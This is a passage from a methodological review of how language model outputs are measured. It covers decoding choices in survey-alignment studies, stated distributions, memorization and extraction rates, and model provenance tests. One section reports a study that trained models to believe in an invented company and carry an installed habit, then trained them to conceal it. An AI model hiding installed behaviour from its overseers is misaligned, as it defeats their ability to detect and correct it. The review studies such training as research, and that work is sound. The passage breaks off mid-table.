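The model is closest to China with greedy decoding and to the United States with sampling. The difference between Americans and Britons is 0.009, and between Americans and Iranians it is 0.046. The greedy answers are about four times as far from the American average as Iranians are, while the sampled answers are about as far from it as some Western countries are from each other. Under KL divergence, switching from greedy decoding to sampling also changes the nearest country, from Iran to a tie between the United States and the United Kingdom.

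Libovický concludes that greedy decoding underestimates alignment. With English prompts, the mean squared difference between greedy answers and the American averages ranged from 0.082 to 0.199 across the four models and two kinds of prompt. However, a single real respondent would also look far from their own country. If a population splits evenly over four options, the expected squared difference between one randomly chosen person and the population average is 0.139, twice the largest gap between any two countries in the study (0.069). A greedy run also gives one answer per question, so large distances are unsurprising, and it makes little sense to judge them against differences between national averages.

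### What more responses can fix

Greedy decoding produces a different distribution from sampling. It puts all the probability on one response, so repeating it gives the same response each time. Changing the temperature or top-p, or asking the model to reason, also changes the distribution. So does asking all the questions in one conversation, because each answer can then depend on earlier ones. A researcher who reads log-probabilities for each question separately, at a temperature of 1, shouldn't expect to match Libovický's sampled results, however many runs there are.

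The number of runs is a different matter, since it affects only how well the researcher estimates a fixed distribution. If the model's answers to a question have mean m and variance σ², and the country's average is μ, then with n runs

expected squared difference = (m − μ)² + σ²/n.

The second term always makes the model look further from the country than it is. For σ² = 0.08, it adds 0.08 with one run, 0.008 with ten and 0.0008 with 100. Even with ten runs, the bias is nearly as large as the whole difference between Americans and Britons. There is also random error, and averaging over 143 questions reduces it less than it would if the answers within a conversation were uncorrelated.

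Libovický tracked how the estimates changed as the number of runs increased, using LLaMA 3 and the American data. The mean squared difference settled to within 0.005 of its final value after about 100 runs. That is precise enough to distinguish between Mistral's values of 0.188 and 0.022, but not to rank countries whose distances differ by only 0.003. Estimates settled sooner when the prompt asked for reasoning than when it asked only for a number.

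KL divergence needed several hundred runs. Libovický doesn't explain why or say how the calculation treats answers that never appear in the sample, but either direction of the divergence has a problem. If the human distribution comes first, the estimate depends on the constant the researcher adds for missing answers until the rare answers have appeared in the sample.

If the model's distribution comes first in the divergence, the bias in raw entropy raises the result by about (K − 1)/(2n), where K is the number of answer options and n is the number of runs. On a ten-point scale, that adds 0.045 with 100 runs and 0.009 with 500. For comparison, the divergence between Americans and Britons is only 0.07. The bias would be smaller for a model that uses only a few of the ten points.

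Many earlier studies used far fewer responses. Of the 25 that Libovický lists, seven took one sampled response per question, three used greedy decoding, five used the model's probabilities, and only four drew 100 responses. Libovický recommends "dozens of samples" in the abstract and at least 100 in the conclusion, but according to the paper's results, 100 would still be too few for KL divergence.

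Sampling whole questionnaires makes it possible to measure how answers to different questions are correlated, which separate log-probabilities don't allow. Libovický correlated the answers to every pair of questions, across respondents for each country and across runs for each model. The *self-correlation distance* measures how much these correlations differ between two countries, or between a model and a country. Sampled Mistral with reasoning was closest to the American averages but had a self-correlation distance of 1.62 from Americans, compared with 0.64 to 0.95 between countries. Its answers were more strongly correlated with one another than people's are. A model can therefore match a country's averages on each question without its runs resembling individual people from that country.

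### Matching the prompt's language to the country

If models absorb a country's opinions along with its language, German prompts should bring them closer to Germans and Czech prompts closer to Czechs. Libovický tested this by correlating each distance measure with whether the language matched the country, and interprets a positive correlation as closer agreement when they match. These are the correlations for the mean squared difference, using the four Western countries:

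| Model and prompt | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, number only | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Mistral, with reasoning | −0.16 | 0.24 |
| EuroLLM, number only | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 2.5, number only | 0.46 | −0.26 |

Changing the decoding method reverses whether matching the language helps or hurts for Qwen, and reverses it in the opposite direction for Mistral with reasoning. With greedy decoding, adding reasoning to Mistral also reverses the result. A researcher could therefore reach either conclusion, depending on settings that many papers mention only in passing.

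But these correlations are too uncertain to support either conclusion. Three languages and four countries give only 12 combinations, of which four match, so each correlation has a standard error of about 0.3. With 12 independent points, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level, and none in the table does. More runs would reduce the error in each distance but wouldn't add countries or languages.

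Including Iran and China creates a different problem. For LLaMA 3, the correlation ranged from −0.19 to −0.03 across the four combinations of prompt and decoding with the Western countries alone, and from 0.18 to 0.34 with Iran and China included. None of the prompts were in Persian or Chinese, so every pairing of a prompt language with either country counts as a mismatch. A model whose answers are closer to those of Western countries in every language will therefore appear to benefit from matching the prompt language to the country. The study would need prompts in Persian and Chinese to tell this apart from a real benefit.

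### When 100 runs matched the log-probabilities

A fairer test of sampling keeps the distribution the same and changes only the method. Lutz, Sen and colleagues came close to this in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025). They gave five models a persona with a race and gender, asked 100 OpinionQA questions, and read the answer distributions from log-probabilities. As a check, they had OLMo-2-7B answer each question 100 times with different random seeds. The sampled frequencies differed from the log-probability distribution by an average Wasserstein distance of 0.034 ± 0.025.

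Sampling noise alone could account for most or all of that 0.034 distance, so two equivalent methods could easily have produced a similar result. If the distance runs from 0 to 1, as the paper's other results suggest, 100 answers drawn from a uniform distribution over four options would differ from that distribution by about 0.036 on average. For probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03, the average would be about 0.025.

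Several features of the test made agreement likely. The prompt told the model to reply only with one of the listed options in a fixed format, so no reasoning could lead it to a different answer. The researchers also adjusted the log-probabilities for the developers' recommended temperature. They used raw frequencies rather than smoothed ones, and a metric that is barely affected by errors in very small probabilities.

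The choice of model also affects the measured agreement. Llama-3.3-70B, another model in the study, gave one option a probability above 0.999 in 88% of cases. If the written answers follow the same probabilities, 100 runs of such a case would be unanimous at least 90% of the time. The Wasserstein distance would then be below 0.001, which is closer agreement than OLMo-2-7B showed. But 100 runs would be too few to distinguish a probability of 0.999 from one of 0.999999, so close agreement on this metric isn't evidence about rare answers.

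How close the two methods need to be depends on the claim. Switching methods can change a model's average distance from human answers by at most the average distance between the methods, which is 0.034 here. That is too small to overturn the conclusion that OLMo-2-7B is closer to human answers than random answers are, since the average distances were 0.13 and 0.25. But it is larger than the gap between the best and worst ways of phrasing the persona, which scored 0.12 and 0.14. A researcher comparing those phrasings would have to check that the ranking is the same with both methods.

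### Asking the model for percentages

A third method is to ask the model to write out the distribution. Asked how Democrats would answer a question, the model might reply "A: 40%, B: 35%, C: 10%, D: 15%". Researchers call this a *stated* or *verbalized* distribution. It requires only one response and no access to log-probabilities.

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* used stated distributions to compare models with 66 countries on 144 World Values Survey questions. It used this method because Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto had found that stated distributions matched human answers better than log-probabilities or sequences of sampled answers did. DeepSeek-R1 aligned most closely with countries such as the United States (0.90) and Chile (0.89), and least with Egypt and Myanmar (both 0.79).

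In *Speak vs. Know*, the same three researchers, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), then questioned what these scores describe. They told Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B and OLMo-3.1-32B to answer as a typical respondent from each country, and compared the stated distribution with the probabilities of the option letters. The two methods gave different most likely answers on 37% of World Values Survey questions, averaged over the three models. When the prompt named no country, the figure was about 38%.

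The stated distributions still matched the human data better, with alignment scores of 0.84 to 0.88, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for log-probabilities. Nearly all of this advantage came from the shape of the distributions. Liu and colleagues also scored only the most likely answer, by counting how many steps it was from the most common human answer. On this measure, the stated distributions did slightly better for two models and slightly worse for the third.

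The human answers had an average entropy of 0.77, on a scale where 1 means all options are equally likely. The stated distributions were somewhat flatter, at 0.83 to 0.87, and the log-probability distributions were far more peaked, at 0.17 to 0.51. This difference affects the score. In the first table in this section, the flatter distribution has the wrong top answer but scores 0.85, higher than the 0.77 for the peaked distribution with the right top answer.

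Flatter distributions don't always fit people better. Pavlovic and Poesio had GPT-3.5 judge offensive texts and compared its stated distributions with those from sampling and log-probabilities. On the Brexit dataset, the stated distributions had an average total variation distance of 0.36 from the annotators' votes, compared with 0.12 or 0.13 for the other methods. The stated distributions were also worse on the other two datasets.

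Pavlovic and Poesio attribute the advantage of sampling mainly to texts on which all the annotators agreed, where confident predictions do better than hedged ones. Annotators were unanimous on 69% of the texts in the full Brexit dataset. But unanimity can't be the whole explanation, because the stated distributions also did worse on a dataset where annotators were unanimous on only 42% of the texts.

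A stated distribution is also a sampled response, so it varies when the researcher repeats the request. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, the smallest Llama model listed 29 travel destinations in one response and 100 different ones over 20 responses. The most likely destinations generally stabilized after a few requests, while the rare ones kept changing. Models also often write probabilities as whole percentages, so an answer with a probability of one in a thousand has to appear as 0% or 1%.

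### Behaviour and knowledge

Liu and colleagues call the log-probability distribution the model's *behaviour* and the stated distribution its *knowledge* of a group. The first label is sound because log-probabilities determine which option the model picks, and sampled answers measure the same behaviour. A stated distribution is a prediction about other people. A model can accurately predict German opinion without expressing German opinions itself, just as someone can estimate how their neighbours will vote without voting the same way.

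The 37% figure needs careful interpretation, however. It comes from comparing stated distributions with next-token probabilities, without any sampled answers. Liu and colleagues warn that a stated distribution can favour an answer the model never gives, but that strictly holds only for greedy decoding. At a temperature of 1, a model with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 will often give its second choice. Some disagreements may also be near ties, since the top answer in a flat distribution can change when the percentages shift by a point or two. And when the prompt doesn't name a country, the model is told to answer the question in one case and to estimate how people may respond in the other, so the two results need not agree.

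The evidence that stated distributions measure knowledge is also mixed. Across 11 countries covered by BLEnD, a test of everyday cultural knowledge, Liu and colleagues correlated each model's accuracy on a country with its opinion alignment with that country. If stated distributions reflect what a model knows, alignment scores based on them should correlate more strongly with accuracy than scores based on log-probabilities. This was true in only three of 12 comparisons, which covered six models and two versions of the test. With 11 countries, the differences are too small to show that log-probabilities reflect knowledge better, but they don't support calling stated distributions a measure of knowledge either.

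The models' stated distributions can also disagree. In the travel study, the two larger Llama models gave the same most likely destination for only 30% of traveller profiles. The study had no human data to show which model was right, if either was, but at least one was usually wrong about what such travellers prefer.

Confusing the two quantities can lead to attributing a model's opinions to the wrong country. When the prompt named no country, Mongolia ranked second of 66 countries in alignment with OLMo-3.1-32B's stated distributions, though the model was trained on almost no Mongolian text. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* had found similarly high scores for Mongolia with DeepSeek-R1, and suggested that the model had learned indirect signals from regional media. Liu and colleagues give a simpler explanation. Mongolian answers to the survey are spread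 almost evenly over the options, so any flat distribution will resemble them.

They then mixed each stated distribution with the log-probability distribution, choosing the weights so that the mixture usually kept the model's most likely answer. Mongolia's rank fell from second to tenth for OLMo-3.1-32B, and by 11 places on average over six models. The model's answers follow only one of the two distributions, so the mixture doesn't describe its behavior. But the fall shows how much Mongolia's rank depended on the method. A simpler check is to compute each country's alignment with a uniform distribution and see whether its alignment with the model is any higher.

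## Attributing an answer to training data

A model's answers can resemble a country's survey answers for many reasons. Claims about training data are usually stronger claims that particular text caused the answer. The most direct test is to train a model on that text and measure what changes.

### Beliefs installed by training

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, cited earlier for comparing sampling with log-probabilities, does this. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.3 70B on news articles, evaluation reports and company messages about an invented company, Nexus Research, and its AI assistant, which has an unusual habit such as promoting itself. In the NATIVE method, they trained the finished chat model. In the GRAFT method, they trained an earlier version that had only learned to continue text, then added the resulting weight changes to the finished model.

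GRAFT and NATIVE both made the models treat Nexus Research as real, but they also made the models more likely to wrongly treat other things as real. The unmodified Qwen3-14B assigned a 1% probability to Harry Potter being real, compared with 25% after GRAFT and 55% after NATIVE.

These percentages are belief scores. The researchers gave the model a prompt such as "Is Harry Potter real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next words. They averaged the result over seven wordings and several system prompts. *Belief separation* is the average score for real entities, such as Marie Curie and penicillin, minus the average for a group of unreal ones, either well-known fictional entities or names the researchers made up, such as "Xelytic Reasoner". A model that gave every entity the same score, whether high or low, would have a separation of zero.

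The researchers also sampled replies because the two words they scored often had little probability. The median combined probability of the two words was below 0.05 for four of the seven wordings with Qwen and five with Llama. A model might, for example, put 0.03 on "real", 0.01 on "fictional" and 0.90 on "a", which it usually continues with "fictional character". Comparing only "real" and "fictional" would give "real" 75%, although most of the model's replies would be "a fictional character".

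Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the sampled replies about 125 entities treated each entity as real. The two measures had a correlation of 0.974 across 72 averages, one for each combination of two models, three training stages, three versions (unmodified, NATIVE and GRAFT) and four classes of entity.

This correlation says less about the two training methods than it seems to. The averages run from almost 0% to 100%, and any sensible measure would put Marie Curie far above Xelytic Reasoner. A third of them also come from the unmodified models, whose log-probability scores are practically the same at every stage. The differences between NATIVE and GRAFT are a harder test. These are the separations after the first stage of training, in percentage points, with GRAFT's lead over NATIVE calculated from them:

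| Model and unreal entities | Log-probabilities: NATIVE | GRAFT | Lead | Sampling: NATIVE | GRAFT | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, made-up | 31.5 | 68.0 | 36.5 | 40.3 | 87.4 | 47.1 |
| Qwen, fictional | 38.7 | 62.3 | 23.6 | 68.2 | 89.8 | 21.6 |
| Llama, made-up | 21.5 | 68.0 | 46.5 | 33.4 | 93.4 | 60.0 |
| Llama, fictional | 48.0 | 81.8 | 33.8 | 80.8 | 96.6 | 15.8 |

Sampling raised every separation, but it increased GRAFT's lead on made-up entities and reduced it on fictional ones.

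The log-probability separations are probably smaller partly because of the scoring rule. The belief score uses the geometric mean of each completion's token probabilities, including the full stop. For a completion of two tokens this is a square root, so odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1 and a belief of 90% becomes 75%. This pulls every score towards 50%, much as smoothing does. But it can't explain why Llama's belief in fictional entities after NATIVE was 45% with log-probabilities and 18% with sampling, since undoing the square root would only lower 45% to about 40%. For those entities, the two scored words probably predicted the model's full replies poorly.

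The sampled figures can't be treated as ground truth either, because they depend on how unclear replies are counted. The researchers discarded replies that the judge labelled "unknown", which for Llama and made-up entities left 32% of the replies after NATIVE and 71% after GRAFT. NATIVE's belief in these entities was higher than GRAFT's by 59.7 points with the unclear replies discarded, 43.9 points with them counted as denials, and 24.6 points with each counted as half.

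The evidence for the ranking is much better. GRAFT had a larger separation than NATIVE on both measures in all four comparisons above. The researchers then trained the models to conceal the installed habit, using two alternative methods. GRAFT still had the larger separation on both measures in all four comparisons after one method, but the differences were close to zero after the other. In that case, Llama's belief in made-up entities was 0.8 points higher for NATIVE with log-probabilities and 3.6 points lower with sampling, with a margin of error of 4.8, so neither training method was clearly better.

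The size of GRAFT's advantage also depends on whether it is expressed in points or as a share of the separation that NATIVE destroyed. For Llama and fictional entities, GRAFT preserved 94% of that separation with log-probabilities and 95% with sampling, but its lead in points halved with sampling because sampling showed less damage. For Qwen and fictional entities, the share rose from 51% with log-probabilities to 71% with sampling, so the two measures don't always agree even when the effect is expressed as a share.

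### How often a model reproduces a passage

The usual test for whether a model has memorized a training passage is to give it the first 50 tokens and check whether greedy decoding returns the next 50 exactly. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) replaced this yes-or-no result with a probability.

One example is a short biography of a Japanese handball player who competed in the 1988 Olympics. Pythia 12B's greedy continuation gives the year as 1984, so the passage fails the usual test for memorization. But when the model samples from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, it reproduces the original text 9% of the time. Someone who sampled ten times would have a 61% chance of seeing it at least once.

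If one sample reproduces a passage with probability q, then n independent samples all fail to reproduce it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 0.001, the chance of at least one reproduction is 10% with 100 samples, 50% with 693 and 90% with 2,302.

The researcher already knows the passage, so they can compute its probability, q, without sampling. One pass through the model gives the probability of each token given the text before it, and multiplying these gives q. This takes the same amount of computation whether q is 0.1 or 10⁻⁹. Estimating a q of 0.001 by sampling, with a standard error of a tenth of its value, would take about 100,000 responses.

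The calculation must use the same decoding settings as the samples it replaces. If sampling is limited to the 40 most likely tokens, the researcher has to drop all the others at each step and rescale the remaining probabilities. A passage with even one token outside the top 40 then has a q of zero, because sampling could never produce it. Hayes and colleagues checked the method on 250 passages by drawing 1,000 samples for each, and the results matched the calculation.

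They also found that which model had the higher extraction rate depended on the decoding method. On 10,000 emails in the training data of both models, greedy decoding extracted more from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, but with sampling, GPT-Neo had the higher rate for every number of samples. Sampling error can't be the cause, because Hayes and colleagues calculated q from log-probabilities. Greedy decoding reproduces a passage whenever each token is the most likely one at its step, even if q is tiny. For example, fifty tokens with a probability of 0.6 each give a q of about 10⁻¹¹. The handball biography has a substantial q, but greedy decoding doesn't reproduce it because one token isn't the most likely at its step.

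The formula applies to one passage at a time and can be badly wrong when applied to an average. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports on ten responses sampled for each of about 1,000 prompts taken from training documents. For the model Comma, 2.15% of the responses reproduced the next 50 tokens. If q were 0.0215 for every prompt, about 20% of the prompts would have produced at least one copy in ten tries. The actual figure was 3.1%, because the copies were concentrated in a few prompts. Prompts that produced at least one copy did so in 6.9 of their ten responses on average.

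Log-probabilities make it practical to search whole books for memorized passages. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, using 50 tokens as the prompt and the next 50 as the target. *The Great Gatsby* has about 27,000 such positions, so drawing 1,000 samples for each would have taken 27 million responses. They counted a passage as extracted if q, the probability of generating the target, was at least 0.001, which requires a geometric mean probability of about 87% per token.

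Most of the models had memorized little of most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost all of *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* book. For each character of a book's text, Cooper and colleagues' maps show the highest q among the overlapping targets that cover it. Taking the highest value helps find memorized text, but it overstates how easily a typical prompt would extract that text.

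*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to models that fill in tokens over a series of steps instead of writing from left to right. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) extends the method to near-exact copies, which are hard to handle with log-probabilities because there are so many of them. With 39 alternatives for each token, a 50-token passage has almost 1.9 million variants that differ in one or two places. *Beam search* keeps only the most probable partial continuations at each step, and adding up the probabilities of the near-copies it finds gives a lower bound on the total probability of all near-copies.

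The q for a passage's exact text can understate how often a model copies it, because it leaves out near-copies. Cooper and colleagues note that greedy decoding often reproduces a passage nearly word for word on the first attempt, even when its q is only about 0.001. Near-copies are easier to detect by sampling, since the researcher only has to compare each response with the passage, but finding rare ones still takes many responses.

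### Memorized or merely predictable

A high q doesn't prove memorization, because some text is easy to predict. If a legal notice has 50 tokens that are each 95% predictable from context, its q is 0.077, which is 77 times Cooper and colleagues' threshold.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) gives an extreme example of the problem. When asked to repeat text, ChatGPT reproduced a *Star Trek* quotation that was probably in its training data, but it reproduced newly written prose just as exactly. A researcher who tried only the quotation could mistake repetition for memorization. The paper proposes comparing the probability of reproducing training passages with the probability of reproducing similar passages from outside the training data.

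Hayes and colleagues made a comparison of this kind for Pythia 2.8B, using the Enron company's emails as training text and emails collected for spam research as unseen text. Passages that had a 90% chance of appearing at least once in 500,000 samples made up 4.4% of the training emails and 0.3% of the unseen ones. This is good evidence that most of the matches came from memorization, but the two collections may also differ in how predictable their emails are, so Enron emails held out of training would have been a better comparison.

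Failing to extract a passage from a model is weak evidence that the passage was absent from its training data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. A model will therefore fail to reproduce most of the text it was trained on.

### Is a model less diverse than its training data?

Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, compared whole collections of text instead of single passages. They took three-token openings from the training data of OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo, and the two tokens that followed each opening. They had the models continue the same openings and measured whether the continuations were less varied than the originals.

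The relevant quantity is *conditional entropy*, the entropy left in the continuation once the opening is known. It equals the entropy of the opening and continuation together minus the entropy of the opening alone. As with ordinary entropy, estimates from raw counts are too low on average. Wu and Farnia derive an approximate shortfall of (M − L)/(2n) nats, where M is the number of possible pairs of opening and continuation, L is the number of possible openings, and n is the number of sampled pairs.

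This bias can make a model look less diverse than its training data even when the two distributions are identical. Suppose there are 100 openings with five possible continuations each, so M − L = 400. The conditional entropy estimated from 20,000 pairs of training data is then 0.01 nats too low, and the estimate from 2,000 pairs sampled from the model is 0.10 nats too low. The model therefore appears 0.09 nats less diverse, which is equivalent to having about 9% fewer equally likely continuations.

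Replacing only the model's sample with exact log-probabilities would reverse the error. The model's entropy would be correct, but the estimate for the data would still be too low, so the model would look more diverse than its data. Training text has no log-probabilities, so it is fairer to compare equal-sized samples from the model and the data.

Wu and Farnia did this, with the same openings for both. Their scores for 20,000 pairs are the exponential of the conditional entropy, which they interpret as an effective number of distinguishable continuations:

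| Model | Training text | Full sampling | Top-p = 0.9 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 338.6 | 297.3 | 287.3 | 218.9 |
| Pythia | 262.6 | 241.8 | 232.2 | 176.4 |
| GPT-Neo | 260.0 | 238.5 | 229.6 | 179.4 |

Even with full sampling, the models scored 8% to 12% below their training text. Finite samples are unlikely to have created this gap. As the number of pairs rose from 5,000 to 20,000, the training text's score rose faster than the models' scores, so the smaller samples understated the gap.

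The score is harder to interpret. Greedy decoding gives each opening one continuation, so the conditional entropy should be zero and the effective number 1, yet the scores are between 176 and 219. Most openings would appear only once in a sample, so counting exact matches would make the conditional entropy close to zero for people and models alike. Wu and Farnia instead use a measure based on the similarity between texts, which treats similar openings as partly the same. Some of the measured variety therefore comes from differences between openings, and OLMo's 12% gap doesn't mean that it has 12% fewer continuations for any given opening.

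The openings also come from paragraphs inside longer documents, but the model receives them without the preceding text, which could account for some of the gap. In a test with longer texts and 16-token continuations, OLMo's average gap fell from 35.3 with eight-token openings to 12.1 with 32-token openings. Wu and Farnia explain that a longer opening leaves fewer plausible continuations. The gap remained in all 27 combinations of model and length, but we can't tell from this consistency what in the training produced it.

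### From correlation to cause

A strong correlation with training data isn't enough to attribute an answer to that data. Comma reproduced 0.9% of passages that occurred once in its training data and 48.5% of those that occurred at least ten times. Only 26 prompts were in the second group, but the difference is too large to be chance. However, text that appears many times, such as licences and page headers, is often predictable too, so either repetition or predictability could explain the higher rate. Replacing the sampled rates with exact probabilities would make the correlation more precise but wouldn't separate these two explanations.

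If different models are compared on the same passages, a difference between them can't be due to one having easier text. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) calculates q this way for two models, one trained to predict text from left to right and one trained to fill in gaps. Extraction from the gap-filling model was low when passages had few repetitions, but exceeded extraction from the left-to-right model when they had many. Longer target passages needed more repetitions for this to happen. A claim about which training method causes more memorization therefore has to specify the number of repetitions and the length of the passage.

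To show that a particular text caused an answer, a researcher needs to know how the model would have answered if it had not been trained on that text. Hayes and colleagues describe two approaches. One is to insert random strings that the model could not otherwise predict into the training data. The other, *counterfactual memorization*, compares models trained with and without a given example. Even with methods designed to reduce the number of models needed, this comparison requires training hundreds of them, which is impractical for large models.

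Training two models for the comparison is more practical, but the model trained without the documents needs other text in their place. In a further experiment, *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* mixed the Nexus Research documents with ordinary web text, trained an early version of Qwen3-14B on the mixture, and then taught it to follow instructions. The control model had the same training, except that web text of the same length replaced each document.

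The model trained on the documents assigned a probability of about 94% to the Nexus Research entities being real. The released Qwen3-14B assigned 25%, so a before-and-after comparison would attribute an increase of about 70 percentage points to the documents. But the control model, which was not trained on the documents, assigned 53%. The documents therefore account for only about 41 points, and the rest comes from other differences in training. These figures are averages over two training runs, which reduces the risk of mistaking chance variation between runs for an effect of the documents.

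A comparison with and without one document can still miss its influence if the same text appears elsewhere in the training data. A famous passage from *The Great Gatsby*, for example, may also appear in study guides and on quotation sites. Removing the novel might then barely change q, even if the model learned the passage from the novel. To find out how much the model depends on the passage, a researcher would have to remove every copy.

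## Attributing text or an API to a source model

Two models trained separately on similar data can look more alike than a model and its own fine-tuned version. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* shows this with a test by Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena that counts how often two models produce matching tokens. Pythia-1.4B scored 0.77 against a fine-tuned version of itself, but 0.80 against a model that its developers had trained from scratch on a deduplicated copy of the same data. The test would have declared the second pair related, with a p-value of about 0.00001, although neither model derives from the other. (A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no relation.)

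Exact log-probabilities wouldn't prevent this mistake, because the two answer distributions really are similar. To show that one model derives from another, a developer needs a trace that separately trained models don't share. The order of the training data can leave such a trace, since developers normally shuffle the data at random.

### A correlation with the order of the training data

Language models remember recent training text slightly better than older text. The researchers call this *palimpsestic memorization*, after parchments on which erased writing still shows beneath the new. A model derived from a developer's model should therefore give slightly higher probabilities to texts that came late in the developer's training run. The test has five steps:

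1. Draw a random sample of training sequences and note when each one appeared in training.
2. Compute the log-probability that the suspect model gives each sequence.
3. Subtract the log-probability from a reference model that is known to be unrelated.
4. Rank the sequences by this difference and by training step, and correlate the two rankings.
5. Find how often a random reshuffling of the training order would give a correlation at least as high. This is the p-value.

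The last step is valid because the original shuffle was random. If the suspect model is unrelated to the training run, every order is equally likely, whatever the texts are and however badly the researcher estimates their probabilities. In the earlier examples of reversed correlations, the estimation error was related to the other variable, but no error can be related to a random shuffle that never affected the suspect model. Crude estimates can therefore make this test miss a real relation, but they can't create a false one.

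The reference model is needed because some texts are much more predictable than others, and this variation swamps the small effect of training order. The researchers tried several reference models when testing Pythia-6.9B-deduped against its own training order:

| Reference model | p-value, 4 million tokens | p-value, 20 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.16 | 0.008 |
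| Pythia-410M | 0.23 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.004 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.0 × 10⁻²⁰ |

Even exact log-probabilities for 20 million tokens gave no detectable signal without a reference model. The best reference was a model of the same size, trained on nearly the same data in a different order.

The correlations were usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but large samples made them easy to detect. All 12 tested models derived from OLMo had p-values below 10⁻⁴, and 25 of the 29 derived from Pythia had p-values of 10⁻⁸ or less. The other four were among the smallest models, and three of them had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. Six unrelated models all had p-values above 0.1. The test also showed that the public model Pythia-2.8B-deduped was probably mislabelled. The model showed no relation to the order of the data named in its documentation (p = 0.91),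 but a very clear one to the order of the original, non-deduplicated data (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰).

### When the API returns only text

If an API returns no log-probabilities, the developer can estimate them by sampling the next token, as in the comparison with OLMo-7B described earlier. The researchers ran the whole test this way on 3 million training sequences, using the first 16 tokens of each as the prompt. The z-scores below, calculated from the published p-values, show roughly how many standard errors each correlation is above zero.

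| Samples per sequence | Rank correlation with true log-probabilities | p-value | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.6 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.9 |
| 16 | 0.92 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.4 |

With one sample, the estimated probability of a token is always 0 or 1. The rank correlation between a yes-or-no variable and a continuous one can't exceed 0.87, so a correlation of 0.71 is surprisingly high. This is probably because many next tokens are either nearly certain or nearly impossible, and one sample is usually enough to tell which.

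For any single sequence, though, the estimate is almost uninformative about training order. A z-score is roughly the correlation times the square root of the number of sequences, which is 1,732 for 3 million sequences, so the correlations with training order were only about 0.002 to 0.003. A correlation of 0.0025 has an expected z-score of 4.3 with 3 million sequences, but only 0.25 with 10,000, which is indistinguishable from chance.

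Aggregation works because the sampling errors are independent of one another and of the training order, so they tend to cancel. Suppose the scores vary between sequences with variance V, and a single sample adds variance S. With k samples for each of n sequences, the average score has variance V/n + S/(nk). For a fixed number of calls, nk, the second term is constant and the first falls as n rises, so sampling once from many sequences is better than sampling many times from a few. Sixteen samples per sequence raised the z-score only from 3.6 to 4.4. Using the same 48 million calls on 48 million different sequences should raise it about fourfold, from 3.6 to 14.

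The rank correlations in the table also overstate how accurate the estimates are for this test. The test uses the difference between the suspect model's log-probability and the reference model's, which varies much less than the log-probabilities themselves. The same sampling noise is therefore a larger part of the difference, and it weakens the correlation with training order by more than the figure of 0.71 suggests.

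The developer also has to replace each zero count with some constant, because the test takes the logarithm of each frequency before subtracting the reference model's log-probability. If the test ranked only the raw frequencies, zeros could rank last and no constant would be needed. The constant affects the ranking, but the paper's account of the method doesn't specify one. A poor choice would make the test less likely to succeed, but because of the random shuffle, it wouldn't cause false accusations.

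The three p-values each come from a single run, so they don't measure *statistical power*, the probability that the test detects a real relation. Chance probably explains why the z-score was lower with 16 samples than with four. If the observed z-scores were the averages over many runs, about 69% of runs with one sample per sequence would give a p-value below 0.001, and about 96% of runs with four would.

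The paper estimates that a test on 64 million tokens would cost $179.20 at GPT-4.1 mini's May 2025 prices. That figure assumes one output token at each position, so it covers reading log-probabilities or drawing one sample, but not drawing 16. At the same prices, the text-only test with 3 million sequences would cost about $24 with one sample per sequence, or about $384 with 16 samples per sequence if the API charged for the prompt every time.

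### When the developer can't query the model

A developer who suspects that a social media account uses their model may have only the account's posts to test. Researchers have tried two ways of testing such text. In the one that needs less computation, they counted how many short phrases the text shared with each batch of training data, and correlated these counts with the order of the batches in training. For text from a Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens and 0.0003 with 19.2 million. The test became much weaker when the model generated text at a low temperature without a prompt, probably because the text was less varied.

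The other method scores the text with log-probabilities from the developer's own models. The developer repeats the last part of training several times with the data in a new order, then checks whether the text is more probable under the original model than under the retrained ones. With 640 tokens from OLMo 2 7B and two retrained models, the median p-value was 0.0014, but a quarter of trials gave a value above 0.06. This method needs far less text because it uses the exact probability of every token, but repeating even 1% of a large model's training is expensive.

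### How many responses it takes to tell two models apart

When both answer distributions are known, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) gives a rough estimate of how many responses are needed to tell which of two models produced them. If the models are equally likely to be the source, JS is the average amount of information, in nats, that one response provides about which model produced it. The initial uncertainty is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. To be wrong only 5% of the time, we can have at most 0.20 nats of uncertainty left, so the responses must provide at least 0.49 nats. That takes at least 0.49/JS independent responses. A standard bound on the error from comparing likelihoods shows that 2.3/JS are always enough.

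For questions with two possible answers:

| Answer's probability under each model | JS | Responses needed | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
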